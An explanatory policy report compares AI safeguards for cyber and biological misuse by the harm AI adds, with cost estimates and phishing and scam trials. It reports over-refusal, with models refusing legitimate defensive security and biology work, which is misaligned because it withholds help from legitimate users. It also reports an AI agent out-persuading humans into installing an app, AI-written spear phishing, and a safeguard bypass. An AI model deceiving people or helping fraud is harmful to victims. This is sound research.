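# Comparing cyber and biological misuse by the harm AI adds, not by total losses

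## What the harm added by AI means, and why it might set the strictness of safeguards

AI developers use safeguards to limit what their models will do for people who want to break into computer systems or build biological weapons. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, running automated filters, checking users' identities, and restricting release. A developer has to decide on safeguards for hacking and biology together, because the same general-purpose model writes software and answers questions about viruses, and people try to misuse it for both. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported stopping both attempted cyberattacks and research that could have led to biological weapons.

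The strictness of safeguards could depend on the total losses a threat causes, or only on the harm AI adds to what would happen anyway. Judged by total losses, cybercrime and pandemics both call for strict safeguards, because both cause very large losses. Judged by added harm, the answer can be different, since a crime may cost a great deal every year while AI makes hardly any difference to it.

### What safeguards do and what they cost

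Besides training models to refuse, developers run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Anthropic set them to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, and it calls this a "safety margin". A classifier's strictness is largely the width of this margin. A wider margin blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones.

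Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should always block malware and sabotage. For now, they also block much of what security professionals do under contract, such as testing a client's defences by attacking them. They let through part of a lower-risk group, and they should allow ordinary work such as repairing known flaws. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* similarly divides biology requests into those a model should refuse for everyone, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and those it should always answer.

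Safeguards' mistakes harm legitimate users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 conversations between AI models and students defending live computer systems in a US college competition. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2 percent of them, counting evasive or uselessly general answers as refusals. The rate was 34.3 percent for analysing malicious software and 43.8 percent for system hardening, which means closing weak points before an attacker uses them. The models refused students who said they had permission more often than the others, 21.8 percent of the time against 11.6. These models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the problem persists. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a software engineer complained that Claude Code had found a flaw in the engineer's own product and that the safeguards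 had then blocked the one-line repair. To get an exemption, the engineer would have had to show an identity document and wait several working days, with no guarantee of approval.

Biologists face a more severe version of this problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The system passed blocked questions to a less capable model. An update in August 2026 cut the number passed on by about 85 percent, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* also reports significant refusal rates on routine laboratory work across the systems it tested.

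Better filters would reduce these drawbacks but not remove them. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. A filter that checks only the question therefore can't reliably tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

### Baseline, uplift and expected harm

The baseline is the harm, or the attacker's chance of success, that would exist without the AI system in question. Anthropic illustrates how it changes over time with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw would have helped an attacker a great deal just before then, when (by assumption) no other tool could find it. The same model would give an attacker no additional help today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

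Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task when AI is added to the tools they already have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define "harmful capability uplift" as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm with an advanced model, beyond what conventional tools already allow. They propose to measure it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

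The people without AI keep their search engines and documents, since taking these away would make the model look more useful than it is. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people with AI did five times as well. If people without AI cannot do the task at all, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. They also want to test the AI alone, to separate real collaboration from cases where the person only passes on the model's output.

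Uplift describes how much AI helps people, but a developer comparing hacking with biology also needs a unit for harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is the usual reference on this. Most developers use capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. The paper discusses a more direct rule, the risk threshold, which sets how much risk is too much. Such a rule might require that the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage rise by no more than a certain number of percentage points. The paper treats risk as a combination of the likelihood of harm and its severity, and an expected value is one way to express both in a single number. If developers state cyber and biological risks in the same unit, deaths or dollars, they can divide their safety effort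 between the two consistently.

Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm per success. Added harm is the difference that AI makes to this product. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it in a form that comes to this:

**Added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)**

- N is the number of attempts in a year.
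- P is the probability that an attempt succeeds.
- h is the average harm from one successful attempt, in dollars, deaths or another fixed unit.

AI can raise any of the three. It may bring in more attackers or let each one try more often (N), make a given attempt likelier to work (P), or make a success more destructive (h). Anterola and colleagues do the subtraction separately for each type of attack and then add up the results. Many writers call the result marginal risk, the term that a 2024 framework for judging open-weight models used. (An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so that its maker can neither monitor nor withdraw it.)

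An invented example shows how total harm can differ from the harm AI adds. Harm A is a common crime with modest losses, and Harm B is a rare attack with enormous losses. AI changes only the chance of success.

| Invented figures | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (N) | 100,000 | 20 |
| Chance of success without AI (P) | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of success with AI (P) | 10.4% | 1.5% |
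| Harm per success (h) | $50,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected yearly harm without AI | $500 million | $200 million |
| Expected yearly harm with AI | $520 million | $300 million |
| Added harm | $20 million | $100 million |

Harm A has the larger total with or without AI, but AI adds five times as much to harm B.

The result depends on the inputs. Suppose that AI also lets criminals make 25 percent more attempts at harm A. The expected cost of harm A then rises to $650 million, of which AI has added $150 million. The ranking reverses, even though harm A has grown by only 30 percent and harm B by 50 percent. This is why Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring marginal risk in absolute terms. They point out that a small percentage rise in heart attacks can kill more people than a large percentage rise in shark attacks. It is also why totals remain necessary. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime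 Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that nobody can judge whether a 10 percent rise in cybercrime is tolerable without knowing how much cybercrime there is.

AI's effect is also harder to measure for Harm B than for Harm A. Harm A happens thousands of times a year, so a change might eventually show up in loss statistics. Harm B happens about once in five years without AI and about once in three with it, so counting cases could take decades to reveal the change. For harms this rare, developers have to rely on experiments and expert judgement.

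### The argument

The case for tying strictness to added harm runs as follows.

1. Safeguards are costly. They withhold help from legitimate users, some of whom are working to prevent the very harms in question.
2. A safeguard on AI can remove at most the harm that AI adds. Attacks that would succeed without AI still succeed when a model refuses to help.
3. The cost of a safeguard should be in proportion to the harm it prevents.
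4. So the strictness of safeguards should follow the harm that AI adds, and not the total losses from cybercrime or pandemics.

The refusal studies support premise 1, though nobody has measured the burden of refusals in dollars or lives, which a full comparison would require. Premise 3 is a fairly ordinary value judgement. Koessler and colleagues discuss a version of it from safety regulation, where an operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is out of proportion to the gain. EU law contains a related rule. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that the burden of an EU measure must not clearly outweigh its benefit, although the paper applies this to tests of AI models and not to safeguards.

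The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which holds for refusals and filters but only partly for monitoring. A criminal who would have acted anyway may leave traces while using an AI model, and Anthropic has committed to notifying the US government of significant misuse patterns. If the authorities then stop that person, the safeguard has prevented harm that would have occurred without AI.

Even if AI adds the same harm in both fields, the safeguards need not be equally strict, because a filter may work well in one field and badly in the other, or block far more legitimate research. The size of a catastrophe still matters through h, and where h is enormous, a tiny rise in P can outweigh everything else in the sum. Such a small chance of very large harm is called tail risk. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for blocking nearly all biology questions at launch, saying that misuse there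 could be catastrophic. A developer that is unsure of P might reasonably be stricter than its best estimate of added harm suggests, but it should defend that choice as a departure from the plain expected value.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

The ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, U, measures performance on proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for dangerous ones, and it does not convert directly into harm. If AI raises a person's chance of success from 0.01 percent to 0.05 percent, U is 5 but the gain is only 0.04 percentage points. If AI raises it from 50 to 60 percent, U is only 1.2 but the gain is 10 points. Most serious attacks also require several steps to succeed, so the overall chance of success, P, is the product of the chances at each step. Doubling the chance at one step doubles P, but P stays tiny if nearly everyone fails at another step.

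Ability also has no effect until someone uses it. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of GovAI therefore estimate attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage separately. They conclude that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to build the hardest component of such a worm, the added damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. That figure assumes AI provides this ability. AI that merely makes an attack cheaper can also increase N without making any attacker more skilled, and a trial that measures success at a single task will miss this effect.

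**Gross added harm** counts only the harm AI adds by helping attackers, while **net added harm** subtracts the harm AI prevents by helping defenders. Suppose, in the invented example, that AI adds $20 million a year to harm A through attackers and saves $30 million through better defence. The gross figure is $20 million and the net figure is minus $10 million, so a filter that completely blocked both uses would leave the public $10 million a year worse off. The formula can give either figure, depending on its inputs. An experiment that gives AI only to people in the attacker's role points towards the gross figure, while losses in an economy where both sides use AI reflect the net one.

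Anthropic relies on this distinction when it allows Fable 5 to find software flaws that other widely available models can also find, because it judges that defenders gain more from finding them than attackers do. Even if defenders gain more on average, some can still lose. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will expose organisations that spend little on security to more attackers, more often. Many of these organisations have relied on not being worth an attacker's effort. A hospital that takes months to install a fix gains little from a model that finds the flaw in minutes.

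**Added harm and averted harm.** Averted harm is the part of the added harm that a given safeguard prevents, usually less than all of it. Suppose the $100 million that AI adds to harm B all passes through one developer's model. If a filter stops 80 percent of the misuse, and half of the people it stops get equally good help from another model, the filter averts $40 million. ./techtipsy in effect puts the figure at zero, arguing that criminals simply use models without safeguards. That would be right if those models were as capable as the guarded one. When the guarded model can do something that no other can, attackers who switch get less help, which is why Anthropic tries to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot find.

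Anthropic has not always followed this reasoning. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, the company's tests showed that several weaker models could produce the same results, and it judged the bypass minor. It still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour, accepting that it would interrupt harmless programming more often. The US government had already restricted access to the model because of the bypass, so the company had reasons to act besides the added harm.

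Reasoning from averted harm becomes risky when every developer does it. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but objects to policies that let a company relax its safeguards once a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Each company may be right that its own safeguard would avert little harm, even though all the safeguards together could have averted a great deal. *Marginal risk is BS*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the whole approach anti-cooperative. It argues that because there are only three to ten leading developers, one developer's share of the risk should be, on a naive count, at least a tenth of the total. The objection is strongest when the baseline already includes rival AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates that baseline from one without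 modern AI, and finds that developers' safety policies don't consistently specify which one they use.

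## Two totals of similar size: cybercrime damage and expected pandemic losses

Published estimates put the yearly cost of cybercrime and the expected yearly cost of pandemics at about $500 billion each. A developer who set safeguards by total losses would therefore guard against hacking and biological misuse about equally. Both figures depend on long chains of assumptions, and neither measures the harm AI adds.

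### The cybercrime estimate

The cybercrime figure comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a GovAI paper by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026). They reviewed 27 estimates of various parts of the cost, 20 of which they calculated themselves from other people's data. Existing figures ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Some of the largest come from a 2018 RAND Corporation study, whose three models gave $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion, the last being about 22 percent of world output. Lukosiute and colleagues have very low confidence in all three as measures of actual losses. Two of the models don't account for how likely attacks are, and one of those two treats every asset, including cornfields, as exposed to hackers. Estimates based on complaints to the FBI also vary widely, from $70 billion if victims report 90 percent of cybercrimes to $630 billion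 if they report 10 percent.

GovAI's own total consists of about $200 billion that individuals lose to criminals, $200 billion in losses and repair costs for businesses, and $100 billion in spending on defence. It covers online fraud as well as hacking, partly because fraudsters often use data that hackers have stolen. It leaves out stolen intellectual property, victims' distress and damage to national security. Lukosiute and colleagues think the harms they could not price may well exceed those in the total.

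The business figure starts from a 2025 UK government survey of 2,180 businesses. The calculation runs as follows.

| Step | Input | Basis | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses reporting a breach or attack in the past year | 43% | Survey | 43% of businesses |
| Share of those that suffered a bad outcome, such as lost money or files | 16% | Survey | 6.9% of businesses |
| Average cost of the worst incident | £8,260 | Survey | £568 per business |
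| Pounds to dollars | about 1.28 | Exchange rate | $726 per business |
| Worst incident to all incidents in the year | × 3 | Judgement | $2,180 per business |
| UK businesses with employees | 1.4 million | Official count | $3.0 billion |
| Private sector to the whole UK economy | × 1.8 | Judgement | $5.5 billion |
| UK to the world | × 32 | Judgement | $176 billion |

Lukosiute and colleagues round the result up to $200 billion. They label three of the multipliers subjective. The least certain is the first, which converts the cost of a business's worst incident into its cost for the whole year. The survey asked only about the cost of the worst incident, but businesses that noticed any attack had about 20 a year on average. The world figure would be about $59 billion if only the worst incident were costly (a multiplier of 1), and about $1.2 trillion if all 20 were equally costly (a multiplier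 of 20). They chose 3 because they expect the worst incident to account for much of a year's damage.

The other two multipliers, both ratios of economic output, extend the estimate to public bodies such as hospitals (1.8) and to other countries (32). Using them assumes that cybercrime costs are proportional to the size of an economy, which may not hold for countries with weaker defences or more enemies. The UK department behind the survey warns against extrapolating its cost data. Lukosiute and colleagues do so anyway because they want only the order of magnitude.

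For individuals, they use a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who lost an average of $49 each to six kinds of cybercrime. They adjust this for inflation, divide it by the share of all cybercrime against individuals that the six kinds represent, and scale the result up to the United States and then the world. The published inputs are inconsistent at this point. The list of inputs gives the share as 14 percent, but the calculation uses 30 percent. With 30 percent the answer is about $207 billion. With 14 percent it would be about $444 billion, which would lift the overall total to nearly $750 billion. (The printed result, $240 billion, matches neither.)

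The defence figure starts from market researchers' estimates of cybersecurity spending in 2024, which range from $155 billion to $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a midpoint and assume that half of it pays for cleaning up after attacks, a cost they have already counted. They give the $500 billion total a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which is wide enough to cover the inconsistency over individuals.

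### The pandemic estimate

Pandemics are too rare for a yearly survey, so economists estimate an expected loss, the average over many years in which most years have no pandemic at all. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, put it at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of world income. They consider only influenza. Their starting point is a function r(s), the chance that a pandemic killing at least s people in every 10,000 occurs in a given year. Adding up this chance over all levels of severity gives the average death rate:

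**Expected yearly deaths per 10,000 people = ∫ r(s) ds**

Fan and colleagues fit the function to influenza pandemics since the 1700s and to insurance models of the worst cases. Severe pandemics, like the one in 1918, contribute 0.93 expected deaths per 10,000 people a year, and moderate ones contribute 0.05. Together, these rates imply about 720,000 expected deaths a year for the 2015 world population, nearly all from rare, severe pandemics. *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk*, an earlier version of the work by Fan, Jamison and Summers, attributes about 95 percent of the expected cost to pandemics that would kill more than 7 million people.

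Fan and colleagues put a dollar value on deaths using studies of how much money people want in return for accepting a slightly higher risk of dying. The value of lives makes up most of their $500 billion total, and lost income accounts for only about $80 billion, or 16 percent. GovAI's cybercrime figure includes no value for lives or suffering. If both totals counted only financial losses, cybercrime would cost about six times as much as pandemics, so the totals are similar largely because they count different kinds of harm.

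Newer estimates are mostly higher. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, estimate losses of $712 billion a year, with scenarios from $350 billion to more than $2.1 trillion. They cover epidemics of all kinds, value each life at $1.3 million, and add lost output and schooling. They put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 at about 1 percent. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues put it at 2 to 3 percent in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a chapter in a 2025 World Bank volume. Their simulations average 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, more than three times Fan and colleagues' figure. They don't put a dollar value on these deaths, but at $1.3 million each the loss would be about $3.3 trillion a year.

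Estimates that count only economic output vary widely too. The GHRF Commission's *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016) gives an average loss of more than $60 billion a year, twice an earlier World Bank figure. *The economic impact*, from the insurance market Lloyd's, models a single hypothetical pandemic that costs $13.6 trillion over five years, and multiplies that cost by the pandemic's probability to get an expected loss of $396 billion. The pandemic total could therefore be a small fraction of the cybercrime total or several times larger, depending on the method and on what it counts.

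### Why these totals cannot rank safeguards

Even precise totals would be the wrong guide for AI safeguards, because the pandemic estimates describe natural outbreaks. Madhav and colleagues explicitly leave out bioterrorism and laboratory accidents, because modelling them would require information about terrorists' abilities and strategies and about safety practices at particular laboratories. Fan and colleagues and Glennerster and colleagues extrapolate from past epidemics. *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, by Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues in the same World Bank volume, treats the deliberate misuse of biotechnology, including with AI, as a separate concern from infections that jump from animals to people.

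Nothing in the $500 billion calculation depends on attackers. The figure would stay the same if a filter stopped every would-be bioweapon maker from getting help from AI, or if AI made bioweapon attacks much more likely.

Pandemic studies can still help estimate h, the harm from one successful attack. Glennerster and colleagues cite a forecast that Covid-19 would reduce world output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raised the chance of an equally costly deliberate pandemic by 0.1 percentage points a year. The added harm would be about $14 billion a year before counting deaths. It would be the same whether natural pandemics cost $60 billion or $3 trillion a year.

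The cybercrime total is closer to what a developer needs because it covers crimes that AI could help with, but most of those crimes need no AI. The survey of individuals was done in summer 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so today's AI models had no part in the losses it recorded. The 2025 business survey includes whatever AI was contributing by then, but GovAI's calculation doesn't separate AI's contribution from ordinary crime.

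### The case for looking at totals anyway

A large baseline does matter when AI makes existing crimes more common or more profitable, because the baseline multiplies the uplift. Lukosiute and colleagues express this as a simple product:

**Added damage = yearly damage at the baseline × percentage rise caused by AI**

On their central estimate, a rise of only 0.2 percent adds $1 billion a year, 2 percent adds $10 billion, and 20 percent adds $100 billion. Some companies and lawmakers have used $1 billion or $100 billion as the point at which harm becomes catastrophic. Lukosiute and colleagues consider 20 percent a relatively modest rise, which could come from making existing attacks more efficient, without any new kind of AI capability. The required rise depends heavily on where the true baseline lies within their interval:

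| Added damage per year | Rise needed if the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |

This is a good reason to take small improvements in criminals' productivity seriously, and a reason not to dismiss cybercrime just because each incident is small. Company policies tend to focus on single disasters, and even WannaCry, the 2017 outbreak of malicious software, cost $10 billion at most. But in a calculation of expected harm, $100 billion spread over millions of frauds counts as much as $100 billion lost in one attack.

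But the multiplication needs a percentage, which can't be derived from the total. The calculation also doesn't work for natural pandemics, because a model that helps someone build a weapon does not make bird flu more likely to spread to people. The comparable baseline in biology would be the expected harm from deliberate attacks without AI, which none of these pandemic estimates provides.

A fifth of the $500 billion cybercrime total is defence spending, which may not grow as fast as losses. If AI raised only the other $400 billion, that part would have to rise by 25 percent to add $100 billion. But AI also creates new targets. For example, criminals can plant hidden instructions that hijack an AI assistant, and the resulting damage would add to any increase from existing types of crime.

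### Why loss data cannot show AI's share

If AI added $10 billion to cybercrime damage next year, nobody could see it in the totals. GovAI's 90 percent interval is $900 billion wide. The width alone doesn't prove that the increase would be undetectable, because a survey that is wrong by the same proportion every year can still reveal a trend. But the surveys also have other problems.

One limitation is sample size. Bank and card fraud makes up more than three-quarters of the average loss in the American survey, but only 1.08 percent of respondents had lost money to it, or about 108 people in 10,000. Assuming simple random sampling, the number of victims in two such surveys would have to differ by more than about a quarter before chance became an unlikely explanation. A 20 percent rise in victims, enough to add $100 billion on GovAI's figures, could therefore go undetected. Detecting a 2 percent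 rise would require more than 1.7 million respondents in each survey. Estimates of the average loss are even less precise, because a few victims lose far more than the rest. The UK survey has a similar weakness. Fewer than 80 of the businesses in its cost data had 250 or more employees, so the average could depend on whether the sample included a very large company.

Crime also changes faster than the questionnaires. GovAI estimates that the six crimes in the American survey made up 30 percent of cybercrime against individuals in 2019 but 14 percent in 2024, as cryptocurrency and investment fraud grew. A survey that repeated the 2020 questions today would miss much of that growth. Complaint figures, meanwhile, rise when more victims come forward, even if crime stays level.

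Even a perfect count of cybercrime losses would not show AI's share without a baseline, and cybercrime was already changing for other reasons. Losses reflect AI's net effect, so a flat total could mean that AI made no difference, or that it greatly increased attacks but improved defence just as much.

Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest that analysts choose a set of attacks that represents the main kinds of cybercrime and weight each by its share of the damage. For each kind, they would track signs that criminals are using AI or benefiting from it: traces of AI-written code in malicious software, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, changes in employment at fraud operations, and regular tests of what AI models can do at each stage of an attack. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would then judge whether AI had raised the damage from a given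 kind of crime by, say, 20 percent.

These signs should appear sooner than any change in the totals, but most of them show only that criminals use AI, not that it increases their takings. A programmer who has a model write malicious code may have been able to write or buy it without AI. Changes in employment are especially hard to interpret. The United Nations estimates that criminals may be forcing about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. Their numbers would fall if AI replaced them, but gangs might traffic more people if AI made each worker more profitable. The panel would have to decide which was happening and how much of the fraud would have taken place without AI, so its percentage would still be an expert judgement.

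## Phishing and fraud: from AI use to AI-caused losses

Online fraud made up 85 percent of the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which is based on complaints from the public. Fraud is also the kind of cybercrime in which criminals' use of AI is easiest to see. But fraudsters can use AI every day without increasing victims' losses. Showing that AI has raised losses takes four steps, and the evidence gets weaker with each one: criminals must use AI, it must make an attempt cheaper or more likely to work, they must make more attempts or succeed more often as a result, and victims must then lose more than they would have without AI.

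### How criminals use AI

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, most of them low-level workers whom gangs had trafficked into the job. In these scams, a worker befriends a stranger online and builds trust over weeks or months, and the gang then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The interviews covered AI from late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish their drafts, to write in languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, and to suggest replies to a victim's latest messages. Some gangs were testing whether one worker could use AI to chat with several victims at once.

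None of these insiders described AI running the trust-building stage alone, and senior staff still handled the final step of extracting the money. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the result of 34 out of 34 doesn't mean that every gang uses AI, but it would be surprising if use were rare.

Amateurs seem to gain less from AI. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas collected 97,895 forum threads about cybercrime and AI, dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 by hand. The practical uses of AI were mostly in low-profit schemes that were already heavily automated, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money, or running social media bots and romance scams. Beginners found ready-made scripts more useful than AI coding tools.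 Forum members were very interested in "dark" chatbots sold without safety limits, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with them.

Forum posts are weak evidence about criminals who have good reasons to keep quiet, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data reveal little about professional fraud gangs. So their findings don't conflict with those from the scam compounds. Interest may also have grown since. When they extended the collection to July 2026, it came to 175,290 threads. That count is a poor measure of AI use, though, because their search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt".

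AI companies and the police also report cases. OpenAI says it has disrupted more than forty malicious networks (Heiding and Lermen, 2025, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*). Lukosiute and colleagues cite Europol, the EU's police agency, on AI-enabled fraud that police have already observed. These reports confirm that misuse happens. But a company's count omits criminals the company missed and those who used another company's model, and it doesn't measure what the people caught would have done without AI.

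### Phishing trials and their comparison groups

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a link or handing over a password. Spear phishing messages are written for a particular person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) ran an early and much-cited trial, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly split them into four groups of about 25.

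| Group | What the researchers sent | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Existing spam, edited until it got past email filters | 12% |
| Human expert | One email, written by experts for the whole group | 54% |
| AI | A personal email, researched and written by AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human checks | The same, with a person free to correct it | 56% |

AI scores 4.5 against the generic email and 1.0 against the experts on the uplift ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose. The relevant comparison depends on what the attacker would have sent without AI. A gang with skilled writers gains no extra clicks, while one that sends crude spam to everybody might gain many.

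Even the 4.5 may overstate AI's contribution, because the generic email also used a different story from the others, and the story alone can change the result a lot. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a field experiment on 7,225 undergraduates in which 37.3 percent clicked on a threat about their course registration, against an average of 13.3 percent across all eight versions of the email.

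The groups were also small, with about three people clicking in the generic group and 13 or 14 in each of the others. With so few people, the true click rate for AI could be almost 30 percentage points above or below the experts' rate. In a much larger study, *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated campaign on about 9,000 university employees, with emails that seemed to come from inside the university. The AI-written emails were again as effective overall as those by communications professionals, and did significantly better when they exploited current events at the university.

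Newer studies have tested other groups of people and newer models, but they are less informative about uplift. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11 percent) clicked. They sent no human-written emails for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether AI affected the number of clicks. It can't be compared with the 54 percent from 2024 either, since both the people and the emails were different. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) has a more useful comparison, since one group of people rated AI-written spear phishing and another rated phishing emails that criminals had sent. But the researchers had ethical concerns about testing such emails directly on their targets, and ratings don't show how many people would have clicked.

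### The cost of an attempt

If AI only matches a good human writer, its main advantage may be its lower cost. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves doing the AI's job by hand for four targets, and averaged 23 minutes researching each person and 10 minutes writing the email. The AI did both for about four cents per target. At the average Russian wage, which they use to represent a low-cost attacker, the manual work costs about $3 per target, about 75 times as much.

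This saving applies only if each recipient needs a separate email. In the trial, one expert email sent to a whole group got as many clicks as the personalised ones, but Heiding and colleagues' profit model counts half an hour of work for every recipient of an expert email. Spreading that half-hour over 25 people brings the cost to about 11 cents each at the Russian wage. An AI email costs about 14 cents in the model, including a minute of human attention, so AI saved nothing on this small group. AI should have an advantage with large and varied groups, where a single email would suit few of the recipients.

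The benefit to an attacker of personalising every email is also uncertain. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written spear phishing at four levels of personalisation. Participants chose to open the link in 36.9 percent of cases. On a 100-point scale, they rated the most personalised messages 7.6 points more convincing than the least personalised, and each extra level raised the odds of choosing the link by about 28 percent. That gain would be worthwhile if personalisation took almost no effort, but hardly worth half an hour of work per target. These were stated choices in a study, and people may behave differently in their own inboxes.

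Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The estimate depends heavily on how often a click leads to a payment. They found no credible figure for criminal phishing, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, which range from 0.6 to 7.9 percent. An attacker who spends $16,120 building the AI tool would break even after 2,859 targets at the highest rate and 54,123 at the lowest. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. It is therefore good evidence that AI lowers the cost of sending personalised phishing, but it can't be used to estimate how much more money victims lose.

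### A trial of longer conversations

Romance-baiting depends on weeks of conversation, which is expensive when people do it. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of a Myanmar operation and found that 87 percent of its about 300 staff worked on making contact and building trust. To see whether AI could replace them, the researchers had volunteers text with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

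Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46 percent) installed the AI's app and about four (18 percent) installed the human's. Participants also gave the AI higher trust scores and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages.

This is a larger effect than any phishing trial has found against a capable human, but the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their ordinary jobs. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and the desperate motivation of forced labour. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending someone your savings. The AI model dated from early 2025, though, and current models may well do better. The trial shows that AI can handle the trust-building stage, but not how it compares with an experienced scammer.

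### Do cheaper attempts mean more attempts?

Cheaper messages increase N, the number of attempts, only if the cost of messages was limiting criminals, which may not have been the case for the scam compounds. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that forced labour still cost less than running the conversations entirely on AI. That was in 2024 and 2025, and falling AI prices or police raids on the compounds could make AI the cheaper option.

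Criminals also face limits unrelated to writing. They need accounts that platforms won't ban and ways to collect the money, and they compete for a limited supply of people who will fall for a scam. Forum members told one another that their markets had become saturated, that automated content had made victims more suspicious, and that some potential romance-scam victims now talked to chatbots instead. If criminals double their attempts but each attempt becomes 40 percent less likely to work, successes rise by only 20 percent.

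Phishing counts don't show whether attempts have multiplied. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, phishing incidents rose from 1,947 in 2022 to 2,245 in 2023. The researchers suggest that AI may be to blame. That is possible, but an incident count can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. Complaints to the FBI are even harder to interpret. Heiding and colleagues cite about 300,000 phishing complaints in 2023, while the FBI's figure for 2025 is 191,561. Yet complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. Changes in who complains, or in how the FBI sorts complaints, probably explain much of this.

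Sending more phishing emails also may not lead to more being read, because defenders can use AI to detect them. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The university delivered about 30 million emails in 90 days, so wrongly blocking 1 percent of them would hold up about 300,000.

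### Losses in complaints that mention AI

The FBI began tagging complaints as "AI related" in its figures for 2025. The tag covered 22,364 of just over a million complaints (2.2 percent) and $893 million of $20.9 billion in losses (4.3 percent). Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the tagged losses, or 7.3 percent of all investment scam losses. The tagged share was only 1 percent for business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into sending payments to the wrong account, and zero for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays.

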